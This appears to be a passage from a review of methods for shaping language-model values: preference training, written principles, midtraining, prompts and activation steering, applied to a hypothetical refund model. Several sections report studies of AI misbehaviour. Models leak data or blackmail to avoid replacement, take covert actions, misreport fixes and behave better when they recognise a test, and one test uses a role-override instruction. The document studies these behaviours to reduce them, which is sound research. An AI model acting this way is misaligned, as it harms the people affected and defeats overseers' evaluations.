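DPO depends heavily on the pairs of answers it learns from. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked how models acquire values during training and found that preference training on widely used datasets hardly changed them, because the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets express similar values. Preference training on pairs built with a wider gap in values could override what supervised fine-tuning had taught. The resulting values also depended on the preference algorithm. DPO moved Foster and Rawski's AI manager considerably toward its targets, using pairs in which the two answers argued for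 different options.

Another study found no such advantage for supervised fine-tuning on survey data. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained the same model, Qwen 3.5 9B, with each method to predict how individual people had answered the World Values Survey, a large international poll. In each DPO pair, the preferred answer was the person's own and the rejected one was a different answer someone else had given to the same question. Supervised fine-tuning predicted 52.9% of test answers correctly and DPO 53.0%. DPO's wrong predictions tended to be closer to the person's answer. Its average error over all predictions was 1.04 points on the answer scale, compared with 1.20 for supervised fine-tuning.

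The studies don't contradict each other, because Ziaei's task was to predict people's answers, while Nie and colleagues wanted to change a model's own values. They suggest that an organisation should compare methods on its own decisions and with its own data before choosing one.

### When a survey has many right answers

Nie and colleagues used a survey with one target rating for each description. Real surveys contain disagreement, and Ziaei mainly asked whether it survives training. The data came from 12 countries. Each training example contained a portrait of a respondent in about 60 words (age, sex, country, religion and general outlook), a question, and the respondent's answer. Ziaei trained models on 100,000 answers (50,000 for those trained by reinforcement learning) to 15 questions and tested them on 10,000 answers to six other questions.

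Ziaei measured both the models' accuracy and how much of the variety in people's answers they preserved. For each country and question, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predicted answers by that of the real ones. A ratio of 1 means the predictions vary as much as the real answers, and 0 means everyone gets the same prediction.

The most accurate model was Tulu 3 70B, a version of Llama 3.1, after DPO training on the survey. The training raised its accuracy from 49.7% to 57.9%, but its ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50. The ratio was 0.11 for Nigeria and between 0.70 and 0.87 for Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. The gain in accuracy is also less impressive because always predicting the most common answer to each question, without using the portrait, would have been right 52.6% of the time.

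These ratios measure variety within countries, but on one question the trained Tulu model's predictions also stopped varying between countries. The question asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10, and the model predicted that all 1,544 respondents in 11 countries would answer 1. The actual averages were 3.44 in Kenya, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria. Many organisations would want their own model to answer 1, but that answer doesn't accurately predict what people in those countries think.

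Survey training caused only part of the loss of spread in the models' answers. GPT-4o also predicted 1 for everyone on this question without any survey training, while the smaller Qwen model kept the full spread after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. In the Tulu family, most of the loss came earlier, when its developers trained the model to follow instructions. That step reduced the overall ratio from 1.22 to 0.59 and opened the gap between the five Western countries and the other seven, which survey training then widened.

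A model that has to give its best guess will also inevitably lose some variety, because people with identical portraits often answer differently. Ziaei calculates that a perfect predictor of the average answer for each portrait would have a ratio of only about 0.31. The trained model's ratio was well above that for the Western countries but below it for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, where the model lost differences that the portraits could have explained. Raising the temperature to 1 did not restore those differences. It changed 3.7% of the Tulu model's predictions and moved the ratio from 0.50 to 0.51.

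A firm could run into a similar problem if it trained a refund model on a survey of its staff. If 60% of staff would approve a certain kind of claim, the model might learn to approve nearly all such claims. That would suit a firm that wants the majority view applied consistently, but not one that wants the model to approve 60% of those claims.

### Separate training for separate cultures

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train a separate version of a language model for each of ten cultures on answers from the World Values Survey. They then tested whether each version could recognise texts that people from its culture consider offensive. If the training works, the version trained for Korea should do better on Korean texts than the other nine.

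The version of a model trained on a culture's survey answers often wasn't the best at judging that culture's moral norms. Adilazuarda and colleagues divided each version's score on its own culture by the best score any version achieved there, then averaged the results. The average would be 1 if every version were the best on its own culture, but it was 0.76 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Survey training also slightly lowered this model's average F1 score on the task, from 30.0% to 28.0%.

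The measure is better at detecting failure than success, because ten identical versions would also score a perfect 1. Qwen2.5 7B's score of 0.92 is therefore not good evidence that its versions had learned distinct values.

The training also affected factual knowledge. Before training, the instruction-tuned Llama model scored 45.4% on MMLU, a test covering subjects such as mathematics and biology. Afterwards, its ten versions averaged 42.8%, ranging from 40.1% to 46.1%, although training on a survey about family and religion should not affect answers to biology questions.

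Adding concrete situations to the survey answers helped in some cases. When Adilazuarda and colleagues combined the survey with NormAd, a collection of social norms illustrated by everyday scenes, the Llama model's score for matching versions to cultures rose from 0.76 to 0.89. Its average performance on the offensive texts rose by about 11 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B improved by less than one point on the texts, and Qwen2.5 did slightly worse.

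## Training on a written statement of principles

Most organisations have documents that express their values, such as a code of conduct, a returns policy or a mission statement, but no formula for those values or survey about them. Developers have been turning statements of principle into training data since at least 2021. The early experiments measured what a model wrote, and some later ones put the model in situations where it had to act.

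### Eighty answers for GPT-3

OpenAI's version began with a customer who wanted GPT-3 to behave respectfully. In *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), the company holds that users must choose the values for their own applications, within the limits of its charter.

The procedure comes from Solaiman and Dennison, in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They chose eight sensitive topics and wrote a position on each. Their position on health, for example, was that the model should not diagnose conditions or prescribe treatment. They then wrote questions, and a professional writer answered each in 40 to 340 words. After fine-tuning GPT-3 on these answers, they tested it and added examples where it had done badly. The final dataset had 80 questions, and only 10 dealt with those weak spots. The other 70 covered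 broad subjects such as history and technology, including one on why San Francisco doesn't build more housing.

The final test used 40 questions that had not guided the revisions. Each model answered every question three times, and three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had produced it. Solaiman and Dennison report that the largest model's average rating rose from 2.86 to 3.93 on abuse and violence, and from 3.20 to 4.56 on health. Each average is based on only 15 answers.

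A program that scores text for toxicity (how likely readers are to find it rude or threatening) also gave the fine-tuned models lower scores than it gave the originals. The ratings improved more in larger models. Fine-tuning had only small side effects on ability. Across 18 tests of arithmetic, language and trivia, the largest drop was two points, in six-digit addition.

The third measure was the word each model most often used to describe a social group. By this measure, the training removed some prejudices and introduced others. Before training, the largest model's top word for Muslims was "Brotherhood", which Solaiman and Dennison read as a reference to Islamism, and after training it was "Heterosexual".

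Solaiman and Dennison believe that the model generalised from the values in its training answers, because 34 of the 40 test questions had no close match in the training data. But the original GPT-3 had not been trained to answer questions helpfully, so 80 careful answers could have taught it to give sensible advice regardless of the positions they expressed. Solaiman and Dennison did train a control model, but they used passages from books and Wikipedia instead of questions and answers. Its toxicity scores fell between those of the other two models. A better control would have used 80 equally careful answers that expressed none of the positions.

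The test also involved no decisions. The ratings are informative for a chatbot that gives health advice, where the text is most of what matters. They would be much less informative for a model that decides refunds, because what a model writes about fairness may not match its decisions. OpenAI listed the method's robustness to real-world prompts as an open question.

### A 46-page code of conduct as training data

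Writing 80 good answers takes skilled labour, and a long policy document would need many more. Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text*, automated the work at IBM. They used two documents: IBM's 46-page business conduct guidelines and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Their method has four steps:

1. A program splits the document into passages, 78 for the guidelines and 38 for the declaration.
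2. A larger "teacher" model writes questions about each passage, then answers them using only that passage. These pairs are the data for supervised fine-tuning.
3. The teacher picks out the passages that express values. For each one it writes a question, an answer faithful to the passage and an answer that contradicts it.
4. After supervised fine-tuning, the smaller model goes through DPO, with the faithful answers as the preferred ones.

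This produced about 123,000 supervised fine-tuning examples and 164,000 DPO pairs for the guidelines, with no human involvement. An earlier IBM project, *Alignment Studio* (2024), had split the same guidelines into individual policies and generated scenarios for each. In one scenario for the duty to protect confidential information, a friend asks an employee about a deal that she knows is secret. A firm could do the same with its returns policy. From "30 days, with some discretion", it could generate a scenario in which a customer returns a kettle on day 33 after a week in hospital.

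Padhi and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and had another language model compare its answers with those of alternative versions. One alternative was only trained further on the document's raw text. Some versions also received the most relevant passage in the prompt (retrieval). The table gives the average share of comparisons each version won.

| Training | Passage in the prompt | Conduct guidelines | Human rights declaration |
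|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text of the document | Yes | 52.4% | 49.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | 38.9% | 49.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | Yes | 39.0% | 47.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | 60.3% | 64.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | No | 61.5% | 64.0% |

Padhi and colleagues write that the version with DPO and no retrieval beat all others on every measure. But on the human rights declaration, it won slightly less often than the version without DPO. When the judge compared those two versions directly on the declaration, it tended to pick whichever answer came first. DPO may have had little effect because its learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, was a hundredth of the rate used for supervised fine-tuning.

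Retrieval made the trained models worse, even when the system found exactly the right passage. Padhi and colleagues suspect that what the model has learned conflicts with what it reads in the prompt. This could be a problem for a firm that trains a model on its policy and later connects it to the policy database to keep it up to date. The results don't include the original Mistral with the right passage in its prompt, which the firm would also want to see because that option requires no training.

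The test questions came from the same pool as the training questions. The 123,000 examples were generated from 78 passages, nearly 1,600 per passage, so many test questions must have closely resembled training questions. The test questions also mostly asked what an IBM employee should do, for instance about a colleague who under-reports hours on a client's project, so they tested knowledge of the policy more than its use.

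One published example shows a possible side effect of this training. When asked for an impression of Donald Trump, the original model gave one, but the model trained on the human rights declaration replied that it didn't have the ability to do impressions. The declaration protects freedom of expression, and nothing in it calls for that answer.

### Ten sentences about a character

Large AI developers use written statements of principles to shape how their assistants behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its document a Model Spec. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published what they describe as the first open version of the method. They wrote 11 constitutions, each with about ten first-person sentences describing a character. The characters range from sarcastic or poetic to "loving" and "flourishing" (an assistant that tells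 hard truths and puts humanity's wellbeing first). They trained three small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) on each constitution.

A larger model first answered a set of questions with the constitution in its prompt, and the model in training answered them without it. DPO then trained the smaller model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. In the next stage, which Maiya and colleagues call introspection, the newly trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and supervised fine-tuning on this text reinforced the character.

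To test whether the character was more than an act, they added instructions to 500 prompts telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer as its real self. A separate program then tried to identify the character from each reply. Models given their character by a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic helpful assistant. Activation steering preserved the character much better than system prompts in Llama and Gemma, but did poorly in Qwen. The fine-tuned models scored highest on average, and the introspection stage raised their scores further.

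In a second test, the original model gave the first reply in its ordinary voice, and the trained model then continued the conversation. After both stages of training, the program's F1 scores for identifying the character were 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. After DPO alone, they were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84.

These results favour fine-tuning over system prompts on the fourth of the six tests, whether a change survives rewording and added context. But the comparison is a little unfair to system prompts. If a model's character comes only from an instruction, and a second instruction tells it to drop that character, it has to disobey one of them. A refund desk faces something similar when a customer writes "forget the policy and tell me what you really think". More often, customers argue, plead or exaggerate, which Maiya and colleagues did not test.

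Maiya and colleagues also compared how coherent the replies were. The fully trained Llama and Qwen models beat their prompted counterparts in about 90% of comparisons, but Gemma won only 56.5%, with a standard error of 6.2 points. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the preferred answers for training, so it may have favoured replies that resembled its own. They acknowledge the risk of circularity.

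The training in these experiments mainly changed the manner of the replies. When somebody asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama refused, and so did the caring, sarcastic, casual, protective and poetic versions, each in its own style. A firm could train its refund model to be warm and candid, confirm that it stays that way despite every attempt to make it act otherwise, and find that it still approves 70% of borderline claims.

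The training made different models more alike. Maiya and colleagues asked each model to adopt one of two traits without naming it, had the judge guess which it had chosen, and ranked about 150 traits from 25,000 such choices. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the "loving" constitution. If this also holds for decisions, a firm that loses access to its model could recover much of the behaviour by training the replacement on the same document.

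Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the deliberately malicious character noticeably reduced the models' abilities, but their own table also shows a drop with the "flourishing" constitution, which describes a character meant to tell hard truths. With that constitution, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9%, a drop of several times the standard error. The same model's score on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, rose from 59.5% to 70.2%. The content of the constitution doesn't explain either change.

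### Explaining the reasons before showing the answers

Example answers can fit more than one principle. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* using two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They first trained each copy on documents discussing a different set of principles. One set explained preferences for some cheeses over others (cream cheese over Brie, for instance) by a liking for affordable things, the other by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed those cheese preferences.

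The two copies then differed on subjects unrelated to cheese. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The fine-tuning data were identical, so the earlier documents must have caused the difference.

The refund examples in which every refused claim was both late and expensive are ambiguous in the same way. Li and colleagues' result suggests that a firm could resolve the ambiguity by first training the model on documents that explain that lateness is the reason for refusal, though nobody has tried this on refunds. They call this stage midtraining because it comes between pre-training and fine-tuning.

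Li and colleagues also tested how the method affects a model's actions. In their scenarios, the model handles email for a company, discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The principles included an explanation of why fear of replacement can distort judgement. They fine-tuned the model only on short conversations, which differed greatly from the test scenarios.

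| Training | Qwen2.5 32B: harmful actions | Qwen3 32B: harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining on the principles, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Midtraining helped most when examples were scarce. With it, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many examples to reach the same result. For Qwen3, midtraining's advantage over fine-tuning with written reasoning almost disappeared once there were enough examples. The midtraining documents totalled 41 million tokens, far more than any firm's code of conduct, but nobody had to write them by hand because they were synthetic.

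The content of the principles also mattered. Li and colleagues extended five rules in two ways, by explaining the values behind each rule or by adding detailed sub-rules of about the same total length. Both reduced harmful actions, but they differed in how well they prevented a model from reinterpreting its own rules to justify doing harm, which Li and colleagues call policy misuse. In Qwen2.5, policy misuse fell from 20% with the bare rules to 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations. A returns policy that includes the reason for its 30-day limit may therefore be better training material than one that lists twenty exceptions.

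*Constitutional midtraining*, a forum post, describes a larger experiment that added 394 million tokens based on Anthropic's constitution to the training of models with 120 billion parameters. The models behaved better than a control and blackmailed less often, but the advantage did not persist in settings with pressure or conflict, both of which are common at refund desks. According to the post, the constitution's content matters more than its structure. This need not contradict Li and colleagues, since explaining a rule adds content as well as changing its form.

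### Principles against covert action

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, ran the widest test of whether written principles carry over to new situations. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. For example, an agent takes a covert action if it breaks a rule and leaves this out of its report.

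Researchers trained two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to read a short list of principles and reason about them before it acts. The list forbids covert actions and strategic deception, and requires the model to report violations and to refuse and escalate if it can't comply. It also rules out justifications such as the greater good. After training, the models quoted and applied the principles in their reasoning.

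The test set had 26 evaluations with more than 180 scenarios. Different researchers built these scenarios independently of the training ones, with different methods and for different uses. This makes them a much harder test of transfer than problems held back from the same generator, which Foster and Rawski used. The table shows the share of runs with a covert action and Apollo Research's figures for how often the models wrote in their reasoning that somebody might be testing them.

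| Share of runs | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Model mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer in both models. Some serious failures remained, and Apollo Research found that in very rare cases a model invented or badly misrepresented a principle.

The improvement was smaller on more ordinary material. One internal OpenAI test uses conversations representative of real use, with prompts that might lead a model to deceive, for instance by claiming to have fixed a user's code when it hasn't. Training reduced deception on this test from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that the two results are not directly comparable because it measured them differently, and says it doesn't fully understand why the reduction was not larger.

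### When the model recognises the test

One possible reason is that the models behaved better when they recognised a test, and the training had made them mention tests more often. When the researchers edited the models' reasoning, covert actions increased if they removed the thought that the situation might be a test and decreased if they inserted it. Recognising a test therefore directly affects behaviour.

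The trained models mentioned tests too rarely for those mentions alone to explain the whole improvement. Even if every run in which the trained o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have contained a covert action, that would account for at most 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which covert actions fell. For o4-mini, the maximum is 5.5 of 8.4 points. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and these figures don't measure that.

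Leaving out this kind of training isn't enough to avoid the problem, because OpenAI found that ordinary reinforcement learning aimed at making a model more capable also made it more aware of tests. OpenAI also warns that the method depends on being able to read and trust a model's reasoning. Most organisations that buy access to a model can't inspect its reasoning in this way.

This limits what a second audit can establish. Audits are fairly easy for a model to recognise because they are repetitive and uniform in format. Suppose the retrained refund model approves 30% of borderline claims when it recognises a test and 55% when it doesn't. If it recognises one audit claim in five, the measured approval rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 55% = 50%, which matches the firm's target, even though the model approves 55% of real borderline claims.

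It is uncertain whether a refund model would behave like this, because the evidence concerns deception, where the right answer in a test is obvious. A model that detects signs of a test might apply the written refund policy more literally or more generously, and there is no evident reason to expect either. A firm can check cheaply by removing the personal details from real past claims and sending them through the same system and in the same format as live ones. It can also compare the approval rate in the audit with the rate for similar live claims. If the two differ, the audit may have missed something about how real claims arrive, even if the model never detected a test.

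### From a developer's principles to a firm's

OpenAI's principles are mostly prohibitions, and a firm has some too. For example, its refund model should never falsely tell a customer that the money is on its way, or conceal a legal right. The study with Apollo Research suggests that training on written principles can make such behaviour much rarer, including in situations the training didn't cover. Applying this result to a firm's model is an inference, because the study used OpenAI's own models and the researchers had access to the training process and the hidden reasoning. Li and colleagues' results make the inference more plausible for other organisations, because they trained Qwen models, which anyone can download.

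A target of 50% approvals is different because the model can miss it by approving too many claims or too few. Under one of OpenAI's principles, the model should assume a violation whenever it is unsure whether an action breaks the rules. That makes sense for deception, but in a returns policy it would lead the model to deny nearly every borderline claim, and approvals would fall from 70% to far below the target. None of the experiments with written principles set a numerical balance between competing interests and then measured whether the model reached it.

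Documents also leave gaps. In both IBM's method and Maiya and colleagues', another language model, the teacher, writes the training answers. If the policy allows "some discretion for hard cases", the teacher's answers determine how much discretion the examples show, which may be more or less than the firm would allow. Before training, experienced staff should decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the teacher's answers. If the teacher approves 80% of them and the staff 50%, the firm should correct the examples first.

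The audit also needs the document in a testable form. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) started from a public list of 211 tenets in Anthropic's constitution. A language model checked whether each tenet described a single, coherent behaviour, and whether an ordinary model could also produce the opposite behaviour for comparison. After this check and the removal of duplicates, 66 tenets remained. "Be fair to customers" is probably too vague to pass the check, but "Tell customers about their legal rights when refusing a claim" would pass, and an auditor could count how often the model does it.

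## Prompts and activation steering compared with fine-tuning

A firm that wants its refund model to be stricter may not need to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning brought Foster and Rawski's AI manager closer to its targets than identity prompts did, but those prompts did not include the weights encoded in the training examples. A fair comparison would give every method the same information about what the model should value. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) came close to this, but its models gave personal advice instead of making decisions for a firm.

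### The same values by prompt, steering and training

Poole and Jahanbakhsh started with 959 people from a nationally representative US sample who had filled in a questionnaire on 19 values, a finer version of Schwartz's ten. They chose 152 of these people's profiles that differed as much as possible. Language models wrote 1,501 dilemmas, each a conflict between two values. In one, the narrator has been offered a funded six-month residency to document street vendors, but elderly neighbours rely on the narrator to deliver their medication, and the narrator's sister has newborn twins.

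For each dilemma, a language model judged which of the 19 values were relevant. Poole and Jahanbakhsh multiplied each value's relevance by its importance to the person and targeted the two values with the highest results. The prompt named and defined these two values, and listed up to two relevant values that mattered less to the person. Activation steering added a signal for each target value while the model ran. For fine-tuning, the researchers had trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of the 19 values, using DPO on about 137 pairs of answers. They then switched on the adapters for the two target values.

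The main model, Llama 3.1 8B, advised each of the 152 people on 132 held-out dilemmas, which gave 20,064 replies per method. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each reply expressed each value, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared these ratings with the person's profile.

One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose a person gives 60% of the weight to achievement and 40% to caring, while a reply gives them 20% and 80%. The average of the two is 40% and 60%. For the person and for the reply, multiply each share by the logarithm of that share divided by the average share, and add the results:

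person: 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.117

reply: 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.6) ≈ 0.132

The divergence is the average of these two numbers, about 0.125. A reply that gave both values equal emphasis would score about 0.007. Poole and Jahanbakhsh don't state the base of their logarithm, so their scores can be compared with one another but not with this example.

The table also gives the rank correlation between the person's values and those in the reply (1 means the same order) and a language model's 1-to-5 rating of the reply's logic. The last two columns come from a second model, Qwen3 8B.

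| Method | Llama: divergence | Llama: correlation | Llama: logic | Qwen: divergence | Qwen: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.176 | 0.131 | 4.00 | 0.185 | 0.096 |
| Prompt with age, gender, party and ethnicity | 0.172 | 0.133 | 3.95 | 0.187 | 0.083 |
| Prompt with all 19 values | 0.152 | 0.292 | 3.64 | 0.146 | 0.399 |
| Prompt with the two target values | 0.141 | 0.372 | 3.81 | 0.128 | 0.541 |
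| Steering | 0.151 | 0.336 | 3.46 | 0.153 | 0.343 |
| LoRA | 0.139 | 0.377 | 3.70 | 0.163 | 0.249 |
| Steering and targeted prompt | 0.133 | 0.478 | 3.16 | 0.133 | 0.543 |
| LoRA and targeted prompt | 0.126 | 0.522 | 3.41 | 0.124 | 0.593 |

On Llama, the targeted prompt did about as well as LoRA, and using both did clearly better than either alone. The same was true for people whose top value was self-directed thought, meaning the freedom to form their own ideas. For them, the divergence was 0.187 with the original model, 0.148 with the targeted prompt, 0.145 with LoRA and 0.130 with both.

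On Qwen, the prompt alone did far better than LoRA alone, and adding LoRA to the prompt lowered the divergence only from 0.128 to 0.124. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that Qwen may follow explicit instructions more readily, which would leave less for training to improve. They also spent less effort searching for good steering settings for Qwen, so the results may understate how well steering works on it.

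Prompts that named the two values at stake worked better than prompts that listed all 19. In a separate test on Llama, leaving out the values that should give way reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.30. A refund prompt written this way would rank a customer's hardship above the 30-day limit without including the whole code of conduct.

LoRA also benefited from the same selection step, because the system chose which two additions to switch on for each question. A firm that trains a single model on one fixed profile would not automatically get that benefit.

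Stronger personalisation also lowered the ratings for logic, though human raters marked replies down less than the language model judge did. When 52 people rated a sample of replies, those from LoRA with the prompt averaged 3.88, compared with 4.10 for the original model.

### Values in the advice, not decisions

For all these scores, Poole and Jahanbakhsh rated the values expressed in the replies rather than the decisions, although the models had to recommend one side clearly. For one person who put achievement and independence first, the original model recommended turning down the residency, but with every method that used the person's values, the model recommended taking it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh do not report how often recommendations changed in this way. A reply could also score better by giving new reasons for the same advice, which would be useless to a refund desk that needed different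 decisions about who gets a refund.

The change was also hard for people to see. In a second study, 51 people rated on a six-point scale how strongly replies emphasised particular values. For the target values, the average rating was 4.44 with the original model and 4.62 with the targeted prompt, even though the automatic rank correlation had nearly tripled. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not repeat this study with steering or LoRA, so readers might notice those changes more.

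Under every method, divergence was largest for people who most valued dominance over others. Combining LoRA with the prompt reduced it from 0.229 to 0.163, still above that combination's average of 0.126 across all profiles. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conjecture that the model's default tendency to be helpful and cautious makes such values harder to express. If so, every method may work less well for a firm that wants its model to be less generous than for a firm that wants it to be kinder.

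### Anti-bias instructions in a realistic hiring prompt

A real system prompt usually contains much more than a statement of values. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether instructions against discrimination still work when a hiring prompt also describes the company. Their study measures decisions, unlike the advice study, because the model has to say whether a candidate should get an interview.

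The models screened real résumés of IT workers. Each résumé appeared several times, with only the name and pronouns changed to signal the candidate's race (Black or White) and gender (male or female). Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a brief reminder of the law to three paragraphs on fair hiring. Prompts in the simple test contained little else. The realistic test added a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. In a harder version, the models were also told that the company could interview only 10 of more than 200 applicants and wanted roughly the top 10%.

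The table shows the gap in interview rates in percentage points, calculated from Karvonen and Marks's published rates and averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means that Black candidates got more interviews than White candidates with the same résumés. The "edit" is a change to the model's internal signals.

| Model | Simple test | Meta description | Meta, with edit | General Motors description and top-10% rule | General Motors and rule, with edit |
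|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 5.3 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 5.7 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | – | – | – |

An auditor who ran only the simple test would have approved all seven models. With Meta's description in the prompt, the same instructions left gaps of more than 6 points in five of them. Gaps by gender were usually smaller and favoured women. The gaps stayed about as large when Karvonen and Marks removed the diversity language from Meta's text, which they had suspected was the cause. Gaps also appeared with a description of Palantir. Nobody has established why a paragraph about company culture has this effect.

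Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer helped at first. With Meta's description, the average race gap was 2.4 points in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.1 in Gemini and 3.9 in GPT-4o. Karvonen and Marks describe this as no measurable bias, which understates GPT-4o's gap. When they added the top-10% rule, the gaps rose to 7.8, 7.4 and 4.6 points, respectively.

In one test of Claude Sonnet 4, the decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of the model's explanations mentioned either. The model accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams, praising her 20 years of experience, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, citing in part his lack of experience at modern technology companies. SUVA's method of reading values from written reasoning would have missed this influence.

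### Removing race and gender from the model's signals

The internal edit starts the same way as activation steering. Karvonen and Marks found a direction for race and another for gender in each model's signals, using artificial texts that differed in the race or gender of the person described.

Suppose texts about White people average 3 along the race direction and texts about Black people average 1. Ordinary steering would add the same amount to both, leaving them 2 apart. The edit sets both to the midpoint, 2, and leaves the rest of the signal unchanged. It does this for every token at every layer, so later steps have much less information about race.

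The edit reduced the average race gap to less than 1 point in all eight combinations of model and company in the table, although the artificial texts looked nothing like the résumés. It also narrowed the gap when only a college affiliation hinted at race. Karvonen and Marks compared candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, with candidates linked to Georgetown or Emory. Before the edit, the gap was 7.6 points in both Gemma 3 12B and Mistral. Afterwards, it was about 2 points in Gemma and about 1 point in Mistral, both in favour of the Georgetown and Emory candidates.

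The 2.5-point limit that Karvonen and Marks report applies only to averages over the four instructions. Some gaps were larger under individual instructions. With one of them, the edited Gemma 3 12B selected women for interviews 5.4 points more often than men.

The edit also changed how many people got interviews. With Meta's description, the original Gemma 3 12B interviewed 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates, and the edited model interviewed 67% of each group. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of the bias, but correcting the bias would not push the rate above what either group had before. Mistral's rates fell below both of its original rates. A refund desk that used a similar edit to stop its model from favouring customers who had praised the firm might remove that bias and still miss its target of 50% approvals.

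In the hardest test, Gemma 3 12B was instructed to accept about the top 10% of candidates for interview. It accepted 59% before the edit and 74% after it, so neither version followed the firm's hiring rule, regardless of the edit's effect on fairness.

The effect on general ability was small in most models. Scores on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, fell by between 0.1 points (Mistral) and 3.7 points (Gemma 3 12B).

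Karvonen and Marks did not fine-tune any model, so their experiment can't show whether training would have held up as well as the edit did. An internal edit also suited their goal, which was to remove the influence of one identifiable feature. Raising or lowering a broad value is harder, and when Nie and colleagues tried steering on Reddit quarrels, it had almost no effect on average.

### Showing the model a person's past choices

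Besides telling a model to ignore something, as an anti-bias instruction does, a prompt can show it how somebody has previously weighed two interests. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* tested this in the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns with a pot that starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. At each of six turns, the player can either pass or end the game by taking 75% of the pot and leaving 25% for the other player. If nobody has taken the pot by the end, both players get nothing in one version of the game and equal shares in the other.

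The prompt contained six choices that a real person had made when dividing points with someone else, a score calculated from those choices, a label for the person's type, and an instruction to act accordingly. The researchers used 56 such profiles and weighted the results by how common each one was.

The error was the average difference between the model's probability of taking the pot at each turn and people's. Across eight models, the profiles reduced this error by an average of 36% in the version with equal shares and 25% in the other. Models given more generous profiles took the pot less often, except on the last turn of the version that ends with nothing, where taking the pot is better for both players. This suggests that a prompt can sensibly carry a preference from one task to another, which the vague prompts for Foster and Rawski's AI manager had mostly failed to do.

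The size of the change was less impressive. In the version of the game that ends with nothing, a player who tossed a coin at every turn would have matched people's behaviour more closely than six of the eight prompted models. The best match in the other version came from GPT-5.4 Mini, which scored below 23% overall on a comprehension test for the game. A close match to human averages is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood either the profile or the game.

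For refunds, the equivalent would be a system prompt with half a dozen past claims and the decisions experienced staff made on them. This would take almost no effort to try, but the firm would have to check the approval rate as well as the direction of the change.

Such a prompt would also need retesting whenever the supplier updates the model. With no profile in the prompt, GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with equal shares, but GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, took the pot almost every time from the third turn onwards.

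### When the prompt changes

Firms also edit their prompts to fix a sentence, add a product or insert a paragraph about tone, and may assume that the instructions they tested earlier still have the same effect. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, using prompts that describe a person, such as someone with a high or low tolerance for risk. They varied 57 attributes one at a time in seven families of small open-weight models and measured how much each attribute shifted the model's choice between two answers.

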